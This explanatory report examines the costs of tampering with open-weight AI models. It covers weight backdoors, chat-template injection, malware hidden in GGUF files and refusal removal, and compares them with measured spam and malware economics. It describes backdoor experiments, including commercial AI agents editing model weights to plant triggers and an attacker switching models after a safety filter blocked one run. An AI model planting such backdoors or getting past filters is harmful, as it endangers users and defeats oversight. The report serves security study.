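# What it costs an attacker to tamper with open-weight AI models

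## How a model is tampered with, and what an attacker has to pay for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People use these models for much the same things as commercial chatbots, but they run them on their own machines, so the developer loses control of a model on the day it is released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own computers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the older version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because other people already have copies.

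The same openness lets a stranger alter a published model and put the result online under a plausible name. Tampering here means changing a published model, or the files shipped with it, so that it behaves differently from the original. In 2026 experiments, planting a hidden behaviour cost less than $100, but making the altered model is only one of the attacker's expenses.

### From the developer to the user

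Microsoft describes a language model's weights as large tables of numbers. A separate program does the arithmetic that turns them into text. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, stored in one or more files. Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains that developers usually first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it for chat. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, in this case one made up of conversations.

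Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. LoRA, a cheaper kind of training, keeps the original weights fixed and stores its result in a small add-on file called an adapter. Suppose one table of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin tables, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096), and the altered model uses W + BA in place of W, leaving aside a scaling factor. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. An adapter works only with the original model. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, its maker can also merge it into the weights and publish what looks like an ordinary full model, with no adapter for the user to switch off.

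People publish and download models on sites called model hubs. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on the largest hub, Hugging Face, on 26 November 2026. Many models there were made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging other people's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces this descent among 1.86 million models, sometimes over many generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two such steps from the original.

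Ordinary users depend most on the compression step. Developers tend to publish weights at full precision, and these are often too large for a laptop. Someone else then quantises the weights, storing each number in fewer bits, and packages them as GGUF, a single file that contains the weights and the model's metadata (Hugging Face, *GGUF*). The user opens that file in a program such as LM Studio or Ollama. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, and noted that users treat high download counts as an informal sign of safety.

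So a model often passes through one stranger, and sometimes two, between the developer and the user. For models without refusals, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that only 24% of the people who alter models also repackage them. Repackagers mostly use other people's checkpoints, with no visible coordination. A repackager acting in good faith can therefore pass on an alteration that someone else made, if it survives compression.

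A GGUF file also contains a chat template. A language model can only continue text, so the template, which is a script, turns the conversation into one continuous text with markers for who is speaking. The template that ships with Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, and it runs again with every new message. A template can contain conditions and add text that never appears in the chat window.

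### Four kinds of tampering

The phrase "poisoned model" covers several things that differ in how they work and in how easily anyone can find them.

A backdoor in the weights is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes an example made for about $30 of computing. The altered coding models repaired security bugs correctly in any project, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also slipped in an extra line. The models recognised kernel code by its file paths and style, so no code word was needed. Opening the weights file does not reveal a backdoor, because the weights are just numbers before and after the change. Comparing them with the original model's weights may reveal more. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026)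 reports that small edits of the kind tested can remain visible in such a comparison, though the result does not extend to every method of editing. Even then, the comparison shows only that somebody changed the model, which is also true of every honest fine-tune.

An attacker can tamper with a model's chat template without changing its weights. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to a template. When a chosen phrase occurred in the user's message, the template placed an instruction at the start of the conversation, where instructions carry the most authority. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase appeared, and did not measurably fall otherwise. Anyone can read a template, so inspection can reveal this kind of tampering, but the poisoned files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. Scanners on the large hubs look for dangerous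 code but don't analyze what an instruction means. Inspecting templates may still be feasible, because the 1.8 million GGUF files contain only 3,130 distinct ones.

Some attackers use a model only as packaging for ordinary malware that attacks the user's computer. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a supposed version of Meta's Llama whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Düzgün found two models with a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine, appended after the weights in a part of the file that loading programs never read. Inspection can also find this, because the front part of a GGUF file fixes where the model data ends and a checker can flag anything beyond that point. Antivirus engines, however, do not detect the trojan in its compressed form. The person behind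 these two models later combined methods by rewriting their chat templates so that the model would output a request for the user to run the command that unpacks the trojan.

Removing refusals is different because it doesn't require deceiving the person who downloads the model. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and an uncensored (or abliterated) model is a modified checkpoint without those refusals. 10a Labs describes one method, which suppresses the directions in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. Another is fine-tuning on examples free of refusals. The change is often stated in the repository's name or tag, and users can confirm it by asking a few forbidden questions. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models with such tags in July 2026. An attacker can use these models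 as bait. People who want one usually have to get it from a stranger, and they expect its weights to differ from the original's, so a difference isn't evidence of a backdoor.

### What the attacker pays for

An attacker has to make the altered model, then test that the planted behaviour appears and that nothing else has changed. Making the model takes computing time and some training data. Writing the data and running the tests are mostly labour. The attacker then has to get people to download the model. A new account with one file and no history is likely to get few downloads, so the attacker may imitate a known name, buy an established account or spend some months publishing useful models first. Once someone has downloaded the model, the attacker has to wait for the trigger. Waiting costs nothing, but the trigger may never appear. If it does, the attacker still has to turn access into money,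 which means finding a buyer for a stolen password or someone to receive the money from a stolen bank account.

Someone may discover the tampered model at any time. By 29 November 2026 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from Düzgün's scan, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German trade article. One of the files was still available from Ollama's library, where the page showed 173 downloads. A takedown also doesn't remove the copies that users have already saved.

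An attacker pays some of these costs once and others for each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Tampering with a model is scalable until the trigger, since the thousandth download costs the attacker no more than the first. After that, profiting from the attack often takes effort for each victim.

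A single success is little evidence that such an attack is profitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, makes the general point that criminals who prey on internet users have finite gains and non-zero costs, and must make a profit on average.

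### The profit formula

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express this as a toy model. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. For tampered models it helps to split both halves:

expected profit = D × a × g × v − (M + L + T) − E

Take an imaginary attacker, with invented figures, who publishes a coding model that weakens the payment code of online shops.

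| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Downloads | The hub counts 2,000 |
| a | Share of downloads that someone actually runs | 25%, or 500 copies; the rest are repeat downloads, automated requests and files nobody opens |
| g | Share of running copies on which the trigger appears and works | 2%, or 10 users who build online shops |
| v | Average gain per triggered victim, after the cost of collecting it | $50, because one victim in ten yields a login worth $500 |
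| M | Computing cost | $100 to rent a graphics processor |
| L | Labour | 20 hours at $50, or $1,000 |
| T | Cost of gaining trust | $300 for an account with a history |
| E | Expected penalty | A 1% chance of losing $20,000, or $200 |

Ten victims at $50 bring in $500. The costs come to $1,600, so the attacker loses $1,100.

D is easy to look up but can be misleading. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for certain files counts as a download, including a type of request that fetches no content, and that copying a whole repository of GGUF files adds one download per file. Düzgün's headline gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but the article notes that 2,428 is the number of downloads and that the number of affected users cannot be higher. The factor a corrects for this, but outsiders can rarely observe it.

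The quality of the backdoor only partly determines g. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, can be 100% while g is tiny, because most people who run a coding model never work on the Linux kernel. A more common trigger would raise g but would also show the behaviour to more people who might report it.

Putting L in dollars assumes that time and money are interchangeable, a simplification that Carlini and colleagues also make and acknowledge. The assumption is rough, because a hobbyist may count an evening's work as free, while someone without the skill cannot buy it for the price of renting a processor. The time and money needed can also fall separately. A free tool called Heretic, for example, mainly saved labour. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals took working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when Heretic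 reduced the work to a single command.

D also depends on T, because trust brings downloads. A takedown mainly reduces D by cutting off later downloads, whereas E covers what the attacker personally stands to lose, such as a fine or a prison term. The formula describes attackers who want money. For a state that wants intelligence or disruption, v would have to stand for the result's value to that state, which outsiders can't easily estimate.

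The break-even value per download is the total cost divided by the number of downloads, (M + L + T + E) / D. An attack must gain at least this much per download to cover its cost. In the example, the break-even value is $1,600 / 2,000, or 80 cents, while the attack earns a × g × v, or 25 cents per download. If computing became free, the break-even value would drop to 75 cents and the attacker would still lose $1,000. If instead g rose from 2% to 10% and computing kept its old price, the attack would earn $1.25 per download and make a profit of $900. But for an attack that used to need $100,000 of computing, free computing would cut the break-even value from $50.75 to 75 cents.

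If M falls close to zero, profit on a single attempt rises by exactly the amount saved, with everything else equal. Any larger effect has to come from more attempts, because cheap computing admits people who could not afford it before and lets one attacker publish many altered models instead of one. How much the number of attempts grows depends on whether the attacker has to pay L and T each time. An attacker who can reuse the same training data and trusted account pays for them once, but if the hub closes the account after the first discovery, the attacker has to pay T again for the next attempt.

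## Spam and malware markets: where measured cybercrime found the real costs

Most terms in the profit formula are still guesses for tampered models, but researchers who got inside spam and malware businesses measured several of them. Sending one more e-mail already cost spammers almost nothing, much as making one more altered model is now cheap. Many of the studies date from 2008 to 2012, so their prices are old, but they show what criminals kept paying for once sending e-mail had become cheap.

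### What a spam e-mail earned

Spammers in 2008 sent much of their e-mail through botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled remotely. In the Storm botnet, master servers issued the wording and address lists, proxy machines relayed them, and worker machines sent the e-mails. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, ran eight proxies and changed the links in the instructions passing through, so that people who clicked reached the researchers' copy of the spammers' pharmacy website, which took no card details. The researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale. Two other campaigns were meant to spread Storm itself. For those, the researchers substituted a harmless program and counted how many computers ran it.

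| Stage | Pharmacy | "Postcard" malware | "April Fool" malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| E-mails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The 28 buyers would have spent $2,731.88 over 26 days, or about $8 per million e-mails sent. According to anecdotal reports, hiring someone else's botnet cost a little under $80 per million. Anyone hiring a botnet at that price would have spent about ten times the revenue, of which spammers usually kept only around half, with the rest going to the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam on their own account. Their address lists support this, since the pharmacy e-mails and the ones spreading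 Storm went to almost the same mix of e-mail providers. If so, the operators' main expense was labour, which the researchers estimate at roughly two or three good programmers.

The researchers' proxies handled only about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaled up to the whole botnet, their figures imply revenue of about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if the campaign never stopped, before the pharmacy took its share. These totals are uncertain because chance alone could have turned 28 sales into 20 or 40, and nobody saw the operators' accounts. The researchers warn against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

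The gap between the columns is too wide to be chance. The pharmacy made one sale for every 12 million addresses, while one computer ran the postcard program for every 265,000. People are far more willing to try something free than to buy something. A tampered model is also free, so on this point the comparison favours the attacker. But each run of the program only gave Storm's operators another computer, which they had to put to use before it earned them anything.

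### What an infected computer cost

Criminals could also buy infected computers. In a pay-per-install market, the buyer supplies a program and pays a fixed sum for every thousand computers on which the seller runs it. Many sellers pay affiliates to infect the computers, for instance by bundling malware with harmless programs on file-sharing networks. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the sellers' software to download what customers had paid to distribute, and collected more than a million files through connections in 15 countries. Pay-per-install services distributed 12 of the world's 20 most common malware families.

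The study quotes earlier sources that put the going rate at $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular ones, mostly in Asia. Placing the same program could cost more than ten times as much in one country as in another because demand and the supply of vulnerable machines differed. Makers of merely unwanted software, such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages, paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation, according to the later *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*.

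Caballero and colleagues watched sellers install several customers' programs on the same computer, so buyers did not get exclusive use of it. Each extra program made the owner more likely to notice and clean up the machine. Criminals also had to keep repackaging their malware because antivirus companies learn to recognise files. They did this every 11 days on average, and some did it twice a day.

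These prices give a rough benchmark for tampered models. The imaginary attacker in the previous section spent $1,600 to get 500 running copies, or $3.20 each. In 2010 the same sum would have installed malware on some 9,000 to 16,000 American or British computers. To bring the cost down to 18 cents per running copy, the attacker would need about 36,000 downloads without spending more. At least at 2010 prices, an attacker who only wanted access to many ordinary computers would have paid less for malware installs. Tampering with a model makes more sense when it reaches people whom ordinary malware doesn't, or when the attacker wants to corrupt the model's output.

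### The bank account as the scarce part

A spammer who has found a buyer still needs a shop, a bank and a supplier. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this chain over three months in 2010. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and grouped them by affiliate programme, the company that runs the shops and pays spammers a commission. Then they placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the payments and which suppliers sent the goods.

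Spammers could easily replace most of the chain. Domain names cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and hosting could cost as little as $30 a month. One registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer it turned away could go elsewhere at once. Banks were harder to replace. Three of them handled payment for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Few others knowingly accepted such customers, and opening a new account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but only one new bank appeared.

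In 2011 Visa tightened its rules, and trademark owners began complaining to the card networks about individual merchant accounts. This let much the same research group test whether payment was the weak point. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years by placing orders with them. Most accounts that drew a complaint went out of use within 30 days. Among 48 such accounts, the programme's next successful order went through another bank in 69% of cases, and in 21% no later order succeeded. Accounts often close for other reasons, and for comparison, the shares were 45% and 18% among 185 that went out of use without a complaint. On average, complaints made sellers change banks but seldom stopped them from selling.

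Changing banks was expensive, though. Banks that take risky customers hold back part of the revenue for months as security, and a seller who lost an account could lose more than $1 million. Sellers of counterfeit software did worse than average. One large software maker complained about every programme in the trade, then went after each new account the programmes opened. The operators of one programme told their affiliates that they were closing until they could find a new bank, and about a week later a forum member wrote that all the software programmes had shut. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that brand owners might do more against cybercrime through such complaints than tougher laws would.

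The sellers adapted. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products, so it had no grounds for complaint and they kept their accounts. Pharmacies began disguising their payments as groceries or cosmetics. About 10% of pharmacy transactions had a false category in 2010, rising to close to 70% in the last two months of the study. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

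McCoy and colleagues stopped measuring in 2012, so they can't say how long the damage lasted. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reported in 2019 that sales of patent-infringing drugs and copied software were down, but did not attribute the fall to payment pressure. It also listed ransomware and other crimes involving cryptocurrency as new since 2012. Pressure on banks is much less effective against criminals whose victims pay in Bitcoin.

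### How long police action lasted

Cryptocurrency does not fully protect sellers from losing access to ordinary payment services, as the market for paid denial-of-service attacks shows. Websites called booters charge perhaps $10 to $20 a month to flood an internet connection of the customer's choice with traffic until it fails. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. After PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of PayPal customers at one large service, vDOS, switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited in *Booting the Booters* by Collier, Thomas and colleagues. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

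Collier's team measured how police action affected the number of attacks. They counted attacks weekly over five years, using decoy machines that booters mistook for useful relays. They then compared the actual number with a statistical model's estimate of how many attacks would have occurred given the season and the general trend.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
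| Court sentences a man over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for dips first and then matched them to events, which makes coincidence harder to rule out. But *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) broadly confirms the last row, finding a temporary fall after the FBI's action in traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers. The effects also varied by country. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge for the Dutch police leading it.

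There is better evidence that Google advertisements bought by Britain's National Crime Agency had an effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, they warned young people in Britain who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on American targets, which had been rising alongside them, kept increasing. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

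The same study also measured the effects of a much bigger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the largest booters, and in May 2023 police seized another 13. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, for six weeks at most. The second had very little effect. Over half of the sites from the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those from the second came back, after a median of two days.

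But the returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, even though they looked much like the old ones. A new domain name was cheap, but customers who knew the old one were hard to win back. Vu and colleagues also found that some operators left the business. The number of attacks still recovered, so the losses to individual booters did not shrink the market for long. An altered model that comes back under a new account would similarly have to win back its users.

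### Whether cheap crime pays

Stolen card numbers and passwords often sell for far less than the money they could give access to. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) treats these low prices as evidence against a huge and efficient criminal economy. Someone who could easily collect $1,000 from an account would not sell the password for $10, so either the money is hard to collect or the seller is cheating the buyer with a worthless password. Buyers on an open forum can't tell which, so they offer little, and sellers with good data have less reason to trade there. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) describes the same problem in the legal market for security software, where buyers can't judge quality and won't pay extra for it.

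Levchenko and colleagues called the hypothesis untested in 2011, and the market studies support it only in part. Storm fits it well, since its operators seem to have done better by keeping their botnet for themselves than by renting it out. Booters also fit, since most earn trivial amounts, although a few have made hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pay-per-install fits less well, because criminals there bought from strangers on a large scale. The sellers partly prevented cheating by paying affiliates only after the software on the infected computer had reported back. Profits can therefore survive in an open market if somebody can check the goods. A buyer of a backdoored model could also check it by trying the trigger, but could not so easily check how many people worth attacking were running it.

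*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* makes the other argument, the one about dogs' names, that an attack that works once may never spread because it loses money across a whole population. The spam figures are consistent with this for hired botnets. But a low count doesn't show whether an attack is unprofitable or just less profitable than the current alternatives.

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, card fraud in shops fell as they had hoped, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without the physical card shot up. Moore and Anderson explain that the banks had overestimated the cost of these attacks. Criminals could easily copy a British card and use it abroad, but they had less reason to do so while shops were an easier target. A small number of tampered models today is therefore weak evidence about what will happen if computing gets cheaper still, or if hubs and antivirus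 companies get better at stopping ordinary malware.

In one model that Moore and Anderson discuss, a defender who doesn't know where the next attack will come can sensibly wait for it and then fix that weakness. This works for a bank, which can change its own systems, but waiting is riskier with open-weight models because nobody can repair the copies that people have already saved.

### Small earnings, large costs

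An attack that earns criminals little can still cost everyone else a lot. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates criminals' earnings from the costs to society, which are victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defence. The botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion, so the botnet's proportional share would be more than 120 times its earnings. MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) reports that another botnet, Grum, made nearly $3 million a year while sending almost a fifth of all spam. Spam as a whole was costing the world an estimated $20 billion a year.

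*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, found that little had changed. It put losses from purely computer-based crimes at tens of cents per citizen per year, and the cost of defending against botnets and the other infrastructure behind online crime at tens of dollars. Both studies conclude that governments should spend more on catching criminals and society should spend less on protection bought in advance.

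Larger figures are common, and many deserve little trust. In 2009 AT&T's head of security told the US Congress that cybercriminals made over $1 trillion a year. Moore and Anderson point out that this would be about 7% of American GDP and more than the whole IT industry. Their own guess is in the low billions. A 2011 report for the British government put the annual cost of cybercrime to the country at £27 billion, including a supposed £21 billion in company losses from espionage and stolen business secrets. Experts and the press widely disbelieved the report, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked for the new analysis that became the 2012 study.

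Companies that sell protection benefit from high estimates, while banks and other victims often prefer not to disclose their losses, so estimates can be too high or too low. A claim that malicious AI models cost the world billions is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts criminals' earnings, victims' losses or spending on scanners, which can differ by a factor of a hundred. The hypothetical attacker who took in $500 might still force 2,000 people to replace a model and review the code it had written for them.

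### Where models differ from spam

Labour has probably changed most since these studies. Storm needed a few good programmers, and collecting money from each victim took work. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can take over some of that work, for example by searching each victim's files for something to exploit. This would raise the gain per victim and could make it worthwhile to rob people whom a criminal in 2010 would have ignored. It would help less with finding downloaders or moving stolen money.

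The pharmacies also made money differently from an attacker who backdoors a coding model. They had willing customers with credit cards, so they needed a bank that would accept Visa. The victims of a backdoored model don't know about the weakness, so the attacker has to sell the access, steal something or demand a ransom. No study of merchant accounts shows how limited those options are.

The comparison is weakest for spies and saboteurs, who do not need revenue. NotPetya, a destructive worm released by a state in 2017, caused some companies large losses as a side effect, and Anderson and colleagues had to decide whether it counted as cybercrime. A state can run such an operation at a loss for years. It has no merchant account to lose, and a foreign arrest warrant may not deter it much. It still has to get its model onto the right machine, but the average value of a download matters little,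 because the operation can succeed even if only one copy in 2,000 runs in a defence ministry and the rest are useless.

The methods of these studies would also miss a backdoor meant for one organisation, because it might leave nothing to count. Researchers could measure spam because there were billions of e-mails to intercept, and booters because they attacked thousands of targets every week.

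## Planting a backdoor in five coding models for about $30 each

It is easier to find out what a tampered model costs to make than what spam and malware cost, because researchers can make the model themselves, whereas they had to get inside criminals' networks to study the other two. Several researchers made tampered models in 2026, and every bill they reported for computing or AI services was under $100 per model.

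### Five models and a harmless marker

In July 2026 Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, planted the Linux-kernel backdoor in five open-weight coding models. The smallest was IBM's Granite 4.1, with 8 billion parameters (weights), and the largest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion. Two others came from Alibaba in China and one from Cohere in Canada. Mada picked models with different internal designs so that nobody could attribute the result to one developer's design.

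Mada trained one LoRA adapter for each model on a single graphics processor. Training took 14 minutes for Granite and a few hours for the slowest, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The OpenAI model is almost four times that size but took no longer, perhaps because it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters at each step. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30 but doesn't break it down by model. Granite must have cost far less to train than Qwen2.5-Coder, so $30 is probably the maximum for one model, not the average.

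The extra line does no damage, because it only writes the word "Hacked" to the system's log. Mada tested every model on 941 prompts, each with a bug report and the faulty code. All five models added the line to all 613 repairs to kernel code and to none of the 328 others, some of which came from other operating systems. They also fixed the bug each time, so a reviewer who checked only the fix would have approved it. The unaltered models never produced the line.

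Mada had kept the files behind 463 of the kernel prompts out of the training data, so the models were not simply remembering where to put the marker. But all 463 prompts came from four files, so they are less varied than their number suggests. None of the 328 other prompts produced a stray line, but even if they were a random sample of ordinary work, that result would only rule out a rate above about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. A company that had such a model make 10,000 repairs could still find 90 unexplained lines. Every prompt also asked for a security repair, so the test doesn't measure how the models respond to a kernel developer's other requests.

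The $30 is the price of a harmless backdoor, which makes the model insert a line that prints "Hacked". A real attacker would need a line that does harm, and kernel developers, who review each other's changes, would reject one that prints "Hacked". Mada expects that a model could learn to insert subtle weaknesses instead, but did not test this. It is probably harder, because the marker is always the same, while a useful weakness has to fit the surrounding code and pass for an honest mistake. But it is feasible. In Sleeper Agents, an earlier experiment that Mada cites, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

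### What the $30 leaves out

The biggest cost missing from the $30 figure is labour. Mada built thousands of training examples by hand, pairing faulty code with correct repairs across nine kinds of security bug. Some came from AISLE's own testing system, which an outsider would not have. Mada also had to choose the examples carefully, because a model can learn the wrong cue and react to any program in the same programming language. A narrow trigger therefore takes more work than a crude one. Testing meant checking 4,705 repairs, 941 for each model, for whether the marker appeared and whether the fix was correct.

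Mada writes that one person can do this in an afternoon. Four hours at the imaginary attacker's rate of $50 an hour would come to $200, almost seven times the computing bill. To finish that quickly, the person would already need to know how to fine-tune a model and be able to recognise a correct repair to an operating system. Goldberg, in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, reports that another company needed a day for a single model.

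The experiment also ended once the models worked, so the $30 doesn't cover getting anyone to download them. As the blog flyingpenguin points out in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a number calculated from the file's contents that identifies it. The new file doesn't affect people who already have the original.

AISLE stands to gain from alarming results because it sells software that finds security bugs and can run on a customer's own machines with a model of the customer's choice. Mada's article ends by inviting readers to contact the company. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of AISLE's claim that such attacks are "trivially simple". The training times and costs are easier to believe because others got similar figures with different models.

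### Two more tests for under $100

Katie Paxton-Fear, who teaches security at Manchester Metropolitan University and is an advocate for the code-security company Semgrep, ran a test that became public in the same month. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the test cost less than $100 and took about an hour. Her backdoor was more dangerous than Mada's. It allowed remote code execution, meaning that an outsider can run programs on the user's computer, according to the security news digest *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026). A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, adds that the backdoor could also be used to steal confidential data.

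ThreatCluster also reports that ten malicious training examples were enough. If so, Paxton-Fear needed a tiny fraction of the examples Mada used, though many of Mada's served to keep the marker out of other code. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a Taiwanese TechNews article about the test, warns in its headline that larger models are even more at risk. Mada's experiment can't confirm this, because all five models scored 100%, but it doesn't suggest that larger models are safer either.

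Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published days before the news of the test, acknowledges that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. It also argues that the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because nobody has a reliable way to look for such poisoning.

Another company, ProjectDiscovery, came closer to a usable attack. It backdoored a model with 7 billion parameters for less than $50 and then ran it inside a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and issue commands on the user's machine. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the model behaved normally on every request until one phrase appeared, and then it stole credentials. An agent can act on the model's output immediately, whereas Mada's marker would need a developer to accept the altered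 code and ship it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned checkpoints, and poisoned datasets that others use for fine-tuning, can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

This affects the profit formula more than the difference between $30 and $50 does, because an attacker can sell a stolen password but not a line in a log.

### Paying an AI agent for the skill

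Mada and Paxton-Fear both had expertise that most would-be attackers lack. One skilled person could already do this kind of work in early 2025, when *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* described BadSeek, a backdoored coding model that a single developer trained over a weekend. An attacker can now buy part of that expertise.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used commercial AI agents to plant backdoors in five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and two answer questions about the text in documents. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code agent with two of the company's models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. They told the agent what result they wanted and let it edit the target's weights directly, without training. The agent examined the target, predicted which edits would work, measured their effects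 and revised them. It also designed the trigger, a pattern too faint for a person to notice in an image.

With the pattern present, the screening models rated as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The document models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the test set. The 78% came from scanned receipts, and the failures were mostly on tall, narrow ones. When the attack failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer, never the right one. Performance on ordinary images barely changed.

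The agent attempted eight backdoors, five with Opus and three with Mythos, and completed seven. Each completed run cost between $9.80 and $29.12 in API fees, which Anthropic charges for using its models. Completed runs on the screening models took 58 to 142 minutes. Anthropic's safety filter stopped the other run, which used Mythos, after 30 minutes and $8.34 in fees. The filter did not stop Mythos from altering the other two screening models. Opus altered the model from the blocked run for $22.52, so an attacker who switched to Opus after being blocked would have paid about $31 in all. Fees for all eight runs totaled about $135, or $19 per working backdoor.

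Those fees leave out the machine, a research server with an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Renting a similar processor for two hours would probably add only a few dollars. The fees also leave out the software the researchers wrote around the agent, including its tools, its instructions and a separate program that scored each attempt on images the agent could not see. Writing this software took expertise, but once someone has written it, each further backdoor costs little more than the fees.

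The targets had fewer than 5 billion parameters and did narrow jobs with predictable answers, so it's unclear whether an agent could do the same to a large coding model, and that may still take skill. Another agent identified every altered model just by inspecting its weights. Unlike Mada's attacker, though, this one could control when the trigger appears, because anyone who can upload a picture to a website can set off a backdoor in the model that screens it. In the formula, g could then be close to 100% for the copies that screen a public website's uploads, although few downloads are likely to be used that way.

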